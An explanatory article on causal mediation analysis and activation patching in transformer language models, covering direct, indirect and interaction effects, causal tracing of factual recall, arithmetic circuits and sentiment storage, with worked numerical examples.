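# Causal mediation analysis of transformers: tracing where intermediate results are stored, passed on and combined

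## What are direct and indirect effects, and how does a transformer hold information?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for finding the route by which a cause produces its effect. It comes from epidemiology, where the cause might be a drug and the effect a patient's recovery. Since about 2020, researchers have applied it to language models. They change a model's input text, observe how the answer changes, and measure how much of that change passes through one chosen part of the model.

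Suppose a model receives the list "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple" and has to give the total number of apples without writing out any steps. It could count three apples before the bar and two after it, then add. It would then have to store the 3 somewhere until the addition, perhaps at the third apple or at the bar. Or it might count all five apples together at the end and never store a 3. The right answer is compatible with all of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses lists in this format and finds that the count restarts after each bar and is stored mainly at the last item or comma of each part. In the procedure it studies, however, the model writes out the partial counts before giving the total.

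### Layers, positions and states

Language models of this kind are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and pass them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Hasani and colleagues use, has 28 layers. We can picture a grid with the token positions running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. Each cell holds a state, which is a vector (a list of numbers), hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. The bottom row holds a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. At the top, the model turns the state at the last position into a score for every token that could come next.

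Two kinds of component compute each row of states from the one before. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) computes something from the state at one position, without access to the other positions. Attention heads carry information between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split the work of a head into two separable parts. A set of weights over positions determines where the information comes from, and a transformation determines what the head takes from the states there and how it writes this at its destination. In models that produce text from left to right, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones.

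The states at the first and second apple cannot contain a count of 3 at any layer, because no information from the third apple reaches them. Such a count can first exist at the third apple. The model produces its answer at the last position, so any information it uses from the list must get there through attention, in one step or several.

A layer does not overwrite the state it receives. It adds to it:

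state after the layer = state before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The usual reason for this design is that it makes deep networks easier to train. A network learns from an error signal that travels backwards through its layers, and the signal tends to degrade when every layer replaces its input outright. Adding each layer's output to its input leaves a path along which the signal passes unchanged. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea back to highway networks and LSTMs, two older types of network, and call the running sum at a position the residual stream. What one layer writes there persists until another layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and individual MLP units delete information by adding its negative.

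So one state has to hold several things at once, such as the token at that position, perhaps a running count, and perhaps something about the sentence. Heads can keep these apart because each works in a small subspace of the vector, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. This separation has limits. *Talking Heads* (2024), a study of how layers communicate, describes a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that indexes the items of a list by their order. When this subspace has to index many items, the model has trouble copying the right one.

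Because components add to the state, information can also bypass any of them. If a head writes nothing, the old state still moves up to the next layer. Elhage and colleagues describe a path that runs from the embedding straight to the output scores, bypassing every layer. This path can supply only a next-token prediction based on the current token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Information moving up through a position can't bypass the whole state there, by contrast, because the state after layer 15, for example, is the sum of everything so far at that position. It can only go around that state through other positions. The bar may have copied the 3 from the third apple in layer 12, and that copy is passed on regardless of what happens at the third apple afterwards. To measure how much any one part contributes, an experimenter has to separate what passes through it from what passes around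 it. Epidemiologists had already faced the same problem when studying patients.

### The drug and the aspirin

The standard example comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A drug causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment and the patient's health is the outcome. Aspirin is the mediator because the treatment changes whether patients take it, and taking it changes the outcome.

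The total effect is the difference in health between taking the drug and not taking it, when patients are free to take as much aspirin as they like. The direct effect is the change in health when patients take the drug but keep to the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. To measure the indirect effect, we withhold the drug and give patients as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so any change in health must come from the aspirin.

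The indirect effect was harder to define than the direct effect. An experimenter can block the path through aspirin by holding aspirin constant, but there is no variable they could hold constant to block the drug's direct action. Pearl's solution is to keep the drug at "no", without blocking its direct path, and change only the mediator to the value it would have had under "yes".

To define the direct and indirect effects, let a stand for taking the drug and a' for not taking it. M(a') is the amount of aspirin a patient takes without the drug, and Y(a, M(a')) is the health of a patient who takes the drug while aspirin intake stays at its no-drug level. Y(a, M(a)) is the ordinary outcome with the drug, and Y(a', M(a')) is the ordinary outcome without it. The direct effect compares Y(a, M(a')) with Y(a', M(a')), and the indirect effect compares Y(a', M(a)) with that same baseline.

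Robins and Greenland treated the problem for epidemiology before Pearl's paper, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition of the "pure direct effect" and renamed it the "natural direct effect". Both names are still used.

Direct and indirect effects are worth measuring separately, even though the total effect is much easier to measure, partly because they can have opposite signs. Pearl recalls a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. A trial that measured only the total effect could find next to nothing and miss two real effects.

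Direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If the patient gets the drug without aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin without the drug, and aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when given the drug, because he then takes aspirin too. All of the benefit comes from interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when treatment and mediator change together. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear systems, but this is not guaranteed in nonlinear systems such as transformers.

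A further difficulty in medicine is that nobody can observe Y(a, M(a')). One would have to withhold the drug to learn how much aspirin a patient takes without it, then give the same patient the drug with everything else as before. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient goes through both conditions in turn, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, explain that statisticians still argue about such quantities because each combines the outcome from one hypothetical world with the mediator from another, and because no data can check the independence assumption usually used to estimate them.

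### The same terms for a model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. A change in the input replaces the drug, and an internal component replaces the aspirin.

| | Drug example | Language model | Counting puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | taking the drug | a change in the input text | one apple turns into a pear |
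| Mediator | aspirin intake | an internal state or component | the state at the third item |
| Outcome | the patient's health | a score computed from the output | the score for "5" against the score for "4" |

To study gender bias, they gave GPT-2 the beginning "The nurse said that" and used the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" as the outcome. In their worked example, this ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to about 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". The total effect is the size of that increase. They then measured how much of the effect passed through single attention heads and neurons (the individual units of the network).

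A researcher studying a transformer can avoid the physician's obstacle by running the model on the same text as often as necessary, recording every state, and copying any one of them from one run into another. The clean run uses the original input (a), and the corrupted run uses the changed input (a'). Y(a, M(a')) is the output of a clean run that contains one state from the corrupted run. The researcher can compute it exactly, without the cross-world assumptions. However, this hybrid run may put the model into a condition that no real text would produce.

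Direct and indirect effects can interact, so they need not add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did for gender bias, which they call surprising in a nonlinear model. I would not assume the same for arithmetic, where a 3 should raise the score for "5" only when it is added to a 2.

Medical researchers have to argue about which variables affect which. In a neural network this is already known, because the computation graph is a complete causal graph from input to output, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers still have to choose a mediator. Whole layers are few and easy to search but hard to interpret. Neurons are more fine-grained, but large models contain too many to test one by one, and a single neuron is often involved in many concepts.

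For the counting puzzle, a researcher could change the second apple to a pear, giving "apple, pear, apple | apple, apple" and reducing the number of apples to 4. If "pear" takes up one token, as "apple" does, every state in one run has a counterpart in the other. The third item is an apple in both runs, so its state can differ between them only through information that attention brought in from the second item. The researcher then copies that state from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the answer moves from 4 towards 5, the state carried something about the first part of the list, and the model used it. If the last position collects each apple separately, the copy should change the answer very little. Even a clear shift towards 5 would not show whether the state carried the number 3 or, for example, only a sign that every item so far was an apple.

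### Probes and interventions

Before these interventions became common, researchers mostly relied on probes. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that researchers train to read a value from a model's states, such as the number of apples so far. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the states contain information about that value.

Finding information in a state with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. Vig and colleagues note that the state may contain the information by coincidence, and that it is hard to distinguish what the model had encoded from what the probe learned during training.

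Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times, separated only by spaces. Three failed: Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, a linear probe on the state at the last position recovered the right number from the first layer onwards, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be perfect prediction). Venkatesh concludes that the models hold the correct count and that an MLP 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer. Setting that MLP's output to zero changed the wrong answer.

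The probe evidence is weaker than the zeroing evidence. The probes for repeated words rest on 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 items, and the text gets longer as the count goes up, so a probe that detected only length would score just as well. The zeroing is an intervention, so it shows that the MLP contributes to the wrong answer, but not that the model already had a usable count. *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, by Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, also follows a count signal from the embedding to the output, for single-digit counts, and locates the failure in the geometry of the final readout.

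A linear probe can also miss a value that the model stores in a form its own later layers can use. An intervention avoids this problem because it relies on those layers instead of a separate probe, and the researcher checks whether the model's answer changes.

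## How does patching split a model's behaviour into two paths?

Patching means copying a state from one run into another. With two ordinary runs and two patched ones, a researcher can work out how much of an input change's effect on the answer passes through that state, how much goes around it, and how much needs both paths at once.

### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic experiment as three runs of the model. For the counting puzzle, with the state at the third item as the mediator, it goes like this:

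1. Choose a clean and a corrupted input that differ in one respect and have different answers. The original list contains 5 apples, and the version with a pear in second place contains 4.
2. Run the model on the clean input and save its states.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input and record its scores for "5" and "4".
4. Run the model on the corrupted input again, but after layer 12, for example, overwrite the state at the third item with the saved one. The later layers compute their results from the altered state.
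5. Compare the scores for "5" and "4" with those from step 3.

Because information moves only upwards and rightwards, the patch changes nothing below layer 12 or to the left of the third item. Researchers usually repeat steps 4 and 5 for every state of interest, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If each word, comma and bar counts as one token, the list has nine tokens, so covering it in a 28-layer model takes 252 patched runs.

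A patch can reveal only what differs between the two inputs. Both versions of the puzzle are lists of fruit, so patching between them cannot locate the states that encode the fact that the input is a list.

The experiment also works in reverse, with a corrupted state placed in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising", and they call restoring a clean state "denoising". Denoising tests whether the clean state is enough to bring back the clean answer, while noising tests whether the model needs that state to keep the answer. The two tests can give very different results for the same state.

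### Scoring the answer

If a patch moves the model a third of the way from "4" to "5", its top answer is still "4", and a researcher who looks only at the top answer sees no effect. Most studies therefore use a graded score. Before a transformer computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The usual measure is the difference between two of these:

logit difference = logit("5") − logit("4")

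At a difference of 0, the two answers are equally probable. Each additional point multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

To compare results across inputs, Zhang and Nanda divide the effect of the patch by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

On this scale, 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1 after the patch, the normalised score is 2/6, or about 0.33. A negative score means the patch moved the answer further from "5" than it was in the corrupted run, and a score above 1 means the patch overshot the clean run.

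Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the state, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logits. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the token already was. A difference between two logits also cancels out any increase they share, such as one from a component that makes numbers in general more likely.

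However, the logit difference can rise because the logit for "5" rose or because the logit for "4" fell. In the corrupted run the model favours "4", so a patch that simply damages the model may bring the two logits closer together. In the example above, damage that brought the logit difference from −3 to 0 would give a normalised score of 0.5 without restoring any count. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately and comparing several measures.

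### Four runs and what they add up to

In the notation from the drug example, Y(a) and Y(a') are the scores of the clean and the corrupted run. Y(a', M(a)) is the score of the corrupted run with the mediator restored to its clean value, and Y(a, M(a')) is the score of the clean run with the mediator set to its corrupted value.

Suppose a weak model has a logit difference of 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, where it rates "5" and "4" as equally likely. Restoring the state at the third item raises the corrupted run to 1. Corrupting the same state lowers the clean run to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but a real experiment would produce a table of the same form:

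| | Mediator clean | Mediator corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Input clean** | Y(a) = 4 | Y(a, M(a')) = 1.5 |
| **Input corrupted** | Y(a', M(a)) = 1 | Y(a') = 0 |

All the effects are comparisons between these four cells:

| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a') | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
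| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Interaction | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | 4 − 1 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

The pure indirect and pure direct effects sum to 2.5, which leaves 1.5 of the total effect unexplained. The interaction fills exactly this gap:

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

To check this, write out the three definitions on the right and add them. Y(a', M(a)) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does Y(a, M(a')), so both cancel. Y(a') appears twice with a minus and once with a plus. What remains is Y(a) − Y(a'), the total effect. The same kind of cancellation gives a second identity:

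total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

In the example, 2.5 = 1 + 1.5. Both identities hold for any four numbers, so they require no assumption about the model.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) works out which paths the pure and total indirect effects cover when the mediator is an attention head or an MLP. Restoring the component's clean value in a corrupted run leaves the paths that bypass it corrupted, so the pure indirect effect includes only what travels through the component. Corrupting the component in a clean run removes both this contribution and the component's interaction with the clean paths that bypass it, so the total indirect effect includes both.

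In the example, a researcher who only restored the state would attribute a quarter of the total effect to it, while one who only corrupted it would attribute more than 60 per cent. Both measurements are correct. They differ because 1.5 points of the effect appear only when the state and the rest of the run are both clean.

The gap can be much wider. If the model needs both routes, each patched run scores 0. The pure indirect effect is then 0, the total indirect effect is 4, and the whole effect is interaction, as with Pearl's patient who recovers only when he takes both the drug and aspirin. If either route alone is enough, each patched run scores 4. Restoring the state brings back the full answer, but corrupting it has no effect because the other route still delivers it. The interaction is then −4. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates and note that real transformers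 can contain both.

### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Pearl keeps the treatment at a' and changes only the mediator, so his term refers to the restoring quantity, which is 1 in the example. Vig and colleagues use Pearl's convention. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term for the corrupting quantity, which is 2.5. They follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who reserved the word "pure" for Pearl's version, in line with Robins and Greenland. The terms "pure indirect effect" and "total indirect effect" avoid the ambiguity.

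The indirect effects also depend on which input is labelled "clean" and which "corrupted". In many studies neither input is damaged. For example, "apple, pear, apple" is as good a list as "apple, apple, apple". If a researcher swaps the labels, the old total indirect effect becomes the new pure indirect effect with its sign reversed, and vice versa, while the interaction stays the same.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

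Vig and colleagues were the first to apply this scheme to language models on a large scale. They ran two sets of experiments, which used different prompts and mediators.

For neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". They replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and patched neurons at the position of that word. Their score was the ratio described earlier, with the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the pronoun that fits it. Because this ratio varied widely between prompts, they expressed each effect as a change relative to its value for the original prompt. The total effect for the nurse prompt was about 92.6. The average total effect was 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for a copy with random weights.

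To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences from Winobias, a dataset for testing how systems interpret pronouns. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. A reader who assumes that "she" is the nurse would expect "was caring". The researchers changed "she" to "he" and again measured the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. The mediators were each head's attention weights, which determine how much the head takes from each earlier word. The average total effect here was only 0.25 in the small model, meaning that changing the pronoun raised the ratio by about a quarter on average. In the largest GPT-2 it was 1.05. These averages exclude prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. Including all prompts lowers the small model's average to about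 0.12.

In both experiments, a small part of the network reproduced the full effect. Ten heads, picked one at a time for the largest gain, matched the effect of patching all 144 heads of the small model. The first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect when the researchers added them. In the neuron experiment, 4 per cent of the neurons were enough to match the full effect.

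More than half of those neurons belonged to the embedding or the first layer. The experiment's design partly explains these strong effects in the lowest layers. The patches were at the position of the changed word, and replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the text.

### Why the effects nearly summed to the total

The near-match mentioned earlier between the total effect and the sum of its two parts concerns the attention heads. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the study, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues found this so consistently that they mostly reported the indirect effects alone. In the longer version, they compared the restoring and corrupting effects for every head and every Winobias prompt. The two effects are equal if there is no interaction, which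 would give a slope of 1. A line fitted to the data had a slope of 1.04, but the R² was 0.78, so individual cases still deviated noticeably from the line.

The small change in the input helps to explain this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the interaction:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the mediator's output when the input changes, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the mediator. H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how strongly the effect of changing the mediator depends on the value of the bypass. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the score depends linearly on the state.

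A toy calculation shows why the pure effects add up to nearly the total effect when changes are small. Suppose the score is m + b + m × b, where m stands for the mediator and b for the bypass, and both start at 0. If both rise to 1, the pure effects are 1 each, the interaction is 1, and the total is 3. If both rise only to 0.1, the pure effects are 0.1 each, the interaction is 0.01, and the total is 0.21. Making the changes ten times smaller reduces the interaction from a third of the total to about a twentieth. Swapping "she" for "he" leaves the rest of the sentence intact and probably changes most of the model's states only slightly, so the sum of the pure effects is close to the total.

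Measurements on other tasks fit this explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their restoring effects and again by their corrupting effects on a task in which one word changes between singular and plural. The two rankings correlated at 0.996, but the correlation was only 0.603 on the gender-bias task, possibly because most heads have effects near zero there, so even a small interaction can change their order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define the mediator as a head's output, whereas Vig and colleagues patched its attention weights, so the two results are not directly comparable. A close match between the sums does not guarantee that both directions pick out the same heads.

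Changing only one word does not guarantee a small interaction either. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes a single word, yet the probability ratio in that example rose more than ninetyfold. The size of the interaction depends on how far the states move and how nonlinear the later layers are, and a model that adds two partial sums may well combine them in a highly nonlinear way.

The effects of patching individual attention heads summed to nearly the effect of patching them all together, with a discrepancy of between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent across the GPT-2 versions. The gap was much larger for neurons. In the small model, the effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another.

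Some of this gap may come from the choice of score. Independent effects that add in a logit difference multiply in a ratio of probabilities. If many neurons each independently raised the ratio by a small factor, and together raised it 113-fold, their separate effects would sum to only about 4.7 (the natural logarithm of 113), close to the observed 4.0. The published averages cannot be used to check how much of the gap this explains, because they combine prompts with very different ratios. But the calculation shows that an interaction that is large on a ratio scale can disappear when measured in logits.

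### What to patch

The attention weights and neurons in the GPT-2 study are two of many possible mediators. The choice of mediator determines which paths bypass the patch, so the same pair of inputs can yield different direct and indirect effects.

| Patched part | Routes that remain around it | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The state at one token after one layer | Other tokens, including those that copied something from this token at a lower layer | The state held information that the later layers used |
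| One head's output at one token | The state it adds to, the other heads, the MLPs, and all other tokens | What this head wrote there mattered |
| One head's attention weights | The content of the states the head copies from, and all other components | Where the head took its information from mattered |
| One token's states at all layers | Only routes that never pass through this token | Something at this token mattered, at an unknown depth |

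In the counting puzzle, restoring the third item's state only after layer 12 leaves its lower layers corrupted. If the bar copied a partial count from the third item in layer 8, it keeps the corrupted version. The restored state can also change again, because heads in later layers may bring in information about the pear from the second item. Restoring the third item's state at every layer ensures that the bar copies a clean value at any layer and that the pear can't alter the third item's state. If this patch has a large effect and the patch after layer 12 has a small one, this suggests that the information had already left the third item by layer 12 or that later layers overwrote it.

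Patching a head's output is a narrower test. If a head in layer 10 brings information about the second item to the third, restoring its output supplies that one contribution and leaves the rest of the state corrupted. The effect may be small even if the third item is essential, because several heads contribute. Patching a whole state may have a large effect, but the researcher cannot tell from it which component produced the relevant part.

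Some patches restore the clean output however the model computes it. If the inputs differ in one token, restoring that token's embedding turns the corrupted input back into the clean one, so the normalised score is always 1. Restoring the state at the last position after the final layer also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. Restoring the states at all positions after any single layer gives 1 too, because every path from the input to the output passes through them. In all three cases, the direct effect and the interaction are zero by construction.

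A similar problem affects components near the end of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" does nothing, because the neuron activates only when it receives both. Corrupting any one of the three parts breaks the answer, so corruption identifies all of them.

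Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching whole states first, which takes relatively few runs, and then patching single heads, MLPs or neurons where the effects are large. A researcher can then use path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another, to find out which components pass information to each other.

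## Where is an intermediate result stored?

To find where a model keeps a result, researchers patch every state in turn and arrange the effects in a map, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Take the problem "(2+3)×4=", which has the answer 20, and change the 3 to a 1, so that the answer becomes 12. Restoring one clean state at a time in the corrupted run might give these normalised scores, which are invented:

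| State restored after | "3" | ")" | "4" | "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the embedding | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| layer 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| layer 12 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 |
| layer 18 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| the last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The top and bottom rows look like this for every model and task, because restoring the changed token's embedding or the final state at the last position always brings back the clean answer, so the informative rows are the ones in between. In this map, the effect moves from the 3 to the closing bracket by layer 12, and to the last position by layer 18. The model may therefore keep the sum, 5, at the bracket until it multiplies.

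### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known maps of this kind are of factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to map GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle".

For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of replacing the Space Needle with another building. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings, and the rest of the prompt was unchanged. They repeated this ten times for each prompt, with different noise each time. Over 1,000 prompts, the average probability of the right word fell from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, a total effect they give as 18.6 percentage points.

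Restoring a single state had a large effect in two regions of the map. One was the last position in the top layers, and this was expected because the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The effect there peaked in layer 15, where restoring one state raised the probability of the right word by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

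The model's state at the end of "Space Needle" cannot reflect that the prompt is about a location, because the model has not yet processed "is in downtown". Meng and colleagues suggest that this state collects various information the model has learned about the subject, and that later attention heads copy this information to the last position.

They also tried to find out which components put the information there. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt. The 6.6 points are not directly comparable with the 8.7 points from restoring a whole state, because a whole state contains everything that the lower layers wrote, while the MLP figure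 covers only the contributions of ten layers.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the last subject token while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. If the answer depends on later MLPs, restoring a state in a low layer should no longer help. States in the lowest layers did lose their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the map alone, because it tests whether the restored information has to pass through them.

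Individual prompts vary considerably around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive state was at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric the model did not depend on "Electric". The most effective layer also differs between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token for each prompt, the average probability rose by 11 points to 19.5 per cent.

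They found similar maps for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirms the pattern for GPT-J and also finds a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token, probably because the model combines the tokens of the name there.

### Does the map show where to edit?

If the middle MLPs hold the facts, changing their weights should change the facts the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this idea. It alters the weights of one MLP so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs play an important role in storing facts.

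Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the map predicts which layer is best to edit. They measured the tracing effect at each layer for 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, then edited the facts at various layers. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a strong tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8 per cent.

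These two percentages are less damaging than they look. ROME's average success score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effects to explain. Most of the layer's influence on the score probably comes from that last layer, where editing failed.

But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the situation that causal tracing creates.

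Editing a layer other than the one causal tracing identifies can work because all layers add to the same running sum. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what several others have added. In their view, causal tracing is still a reasonable way to find which states carry a fact during a run, but finding the best weights to change is a separate problem.

The objection therefore concerns the claim that a fact is stored in particular weights, where it stays from one input to the next. The 5 in "(2+3)×4" exists only in the model's states while it works on this problem. Saying that the closing bracket stores the 5 means that the state there depends on the sum and that the model uses this state to get the answer. Both can be true even if the model keeps a second copy elsewhere or if intervening somewhere else changes its behaviour more effectively.

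### Operands and results in arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, mapped how model components affect answers to questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?". They ran the model on two questions that differed only in their numbers and, without adding noise, copied the output of one MLP or attention layer from the first run into the second. Their main model was GPT-J, and they repeated the experiments on three others.

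Let r be the result of the first question and r' the result of the second. P is the probability of a number in the second run before patching, and P* is its probability afterwards. Their measure is:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r') − P*(r')) / P*(r') ]

The effect is large if the patch makes the first question's result more likely and the second question's result less likely.

Three parts of the map showed strong effects: first-layer MLPs at the operands, attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs at the last position around layer 20. The first was expected, since the operands are the tokens that differ. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the operands to the last position, where the MLPs compute the result.

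This first experiment cannot confirm that conclusion, because the operands and the result changed together. A control therefore used pairs such as 25+7 and 14+18, which have different operands but the same result. A component that carries operands should still have an effect in the control, while one that carries only the result should not.

The two conditions differ in how much of the total effect of all MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, comes from those at the last position in the upper half of the model. In GPT-J this share was 40.2 per cent with different results and 4.4 per cent with the same result. In LLaMA 7B the corresponding shares were 36.1 and 7.5 per cent.

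Part of this drop may come from the formula. When r and r' are the same number, it simplifies to:

effect = ½ × (P* − P)² / (P × P*)

Squaring shrinks weak effects more than strong ones. If a patch raises the probability of r by 10 per cent and leaves r' unchanged, the original formula gives an effect of 0.05. If r and r' are the same result and the patch raises its probability by 10 per cent, the effect is only about 0.0045. If the probability doubles instead, the effect is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Components with weak effects therefore lose some of their share even if they carry the same information as before.

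The last-position MLPs had their largest effect in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but in layers 14 to 18 when the result was the same. Squaring alone would not have changed which layers had the largest effect. Attention's effect peaked at layer 13 in both conditions, which fits the idea that attention carries operands.

Two other tasks served as further controls. In one, the model read how many of two kinds of object Paul has and had to repeat one of the numbers. This required a numerical answer but no calculation, and the late MLPs' share was only 8.7 per cent. In the other, the model answered factual questions, and their share was 4.2 per cent.

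Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the neurons in layer 19 by their effect on each task. Half of the top 400 neurons for sums in digits were also in the top 400 for sums in words. Arithmetic shared 22 to 23 per cent of its top neurons with repeating a number, and no more than expected by chance with factual questions. The late MLPs therefore seem to do something specific to calculation.

A sum of two numbers has no intermediate result, since the only value the model has to compute is the answer. A question like "What is the difference between n1 and the ratio between n2 and n3?" has one, the ratio. GPT-J answered fewer than 10 per cent of such questions correctly, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, until it reached about 40 per cent. The share of the late MLPs at the last position rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. These experiments changed the operands and did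 not test for the ratio on its own, so they do not show where the model stores it.

### Results held at commas and line breaks

The evidence that models gather information at a token in the middle of the text is better for sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 short movie reviews that followed one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is".

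To complete the prompt, some attention heads at the last position read the adjective and the verb directly. Other heads write the sentiment of these two words into the state at the last "movie", and heads in later layers read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this intermediate storage at a neutral word the "summarization motif". The two routes together use nine heads.

A test on real reviews used a single direction in the space of states to separate positive from negative text. Removing only each state's component along this direction, at every position, reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 76 per cent. Doing so only at commas reduced it by 36 per cent. A comma expresses no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment information removed there must have come from earlier words. Those words still carried their own sentiment, but the model could not fully make up for the loss by reading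 them again.

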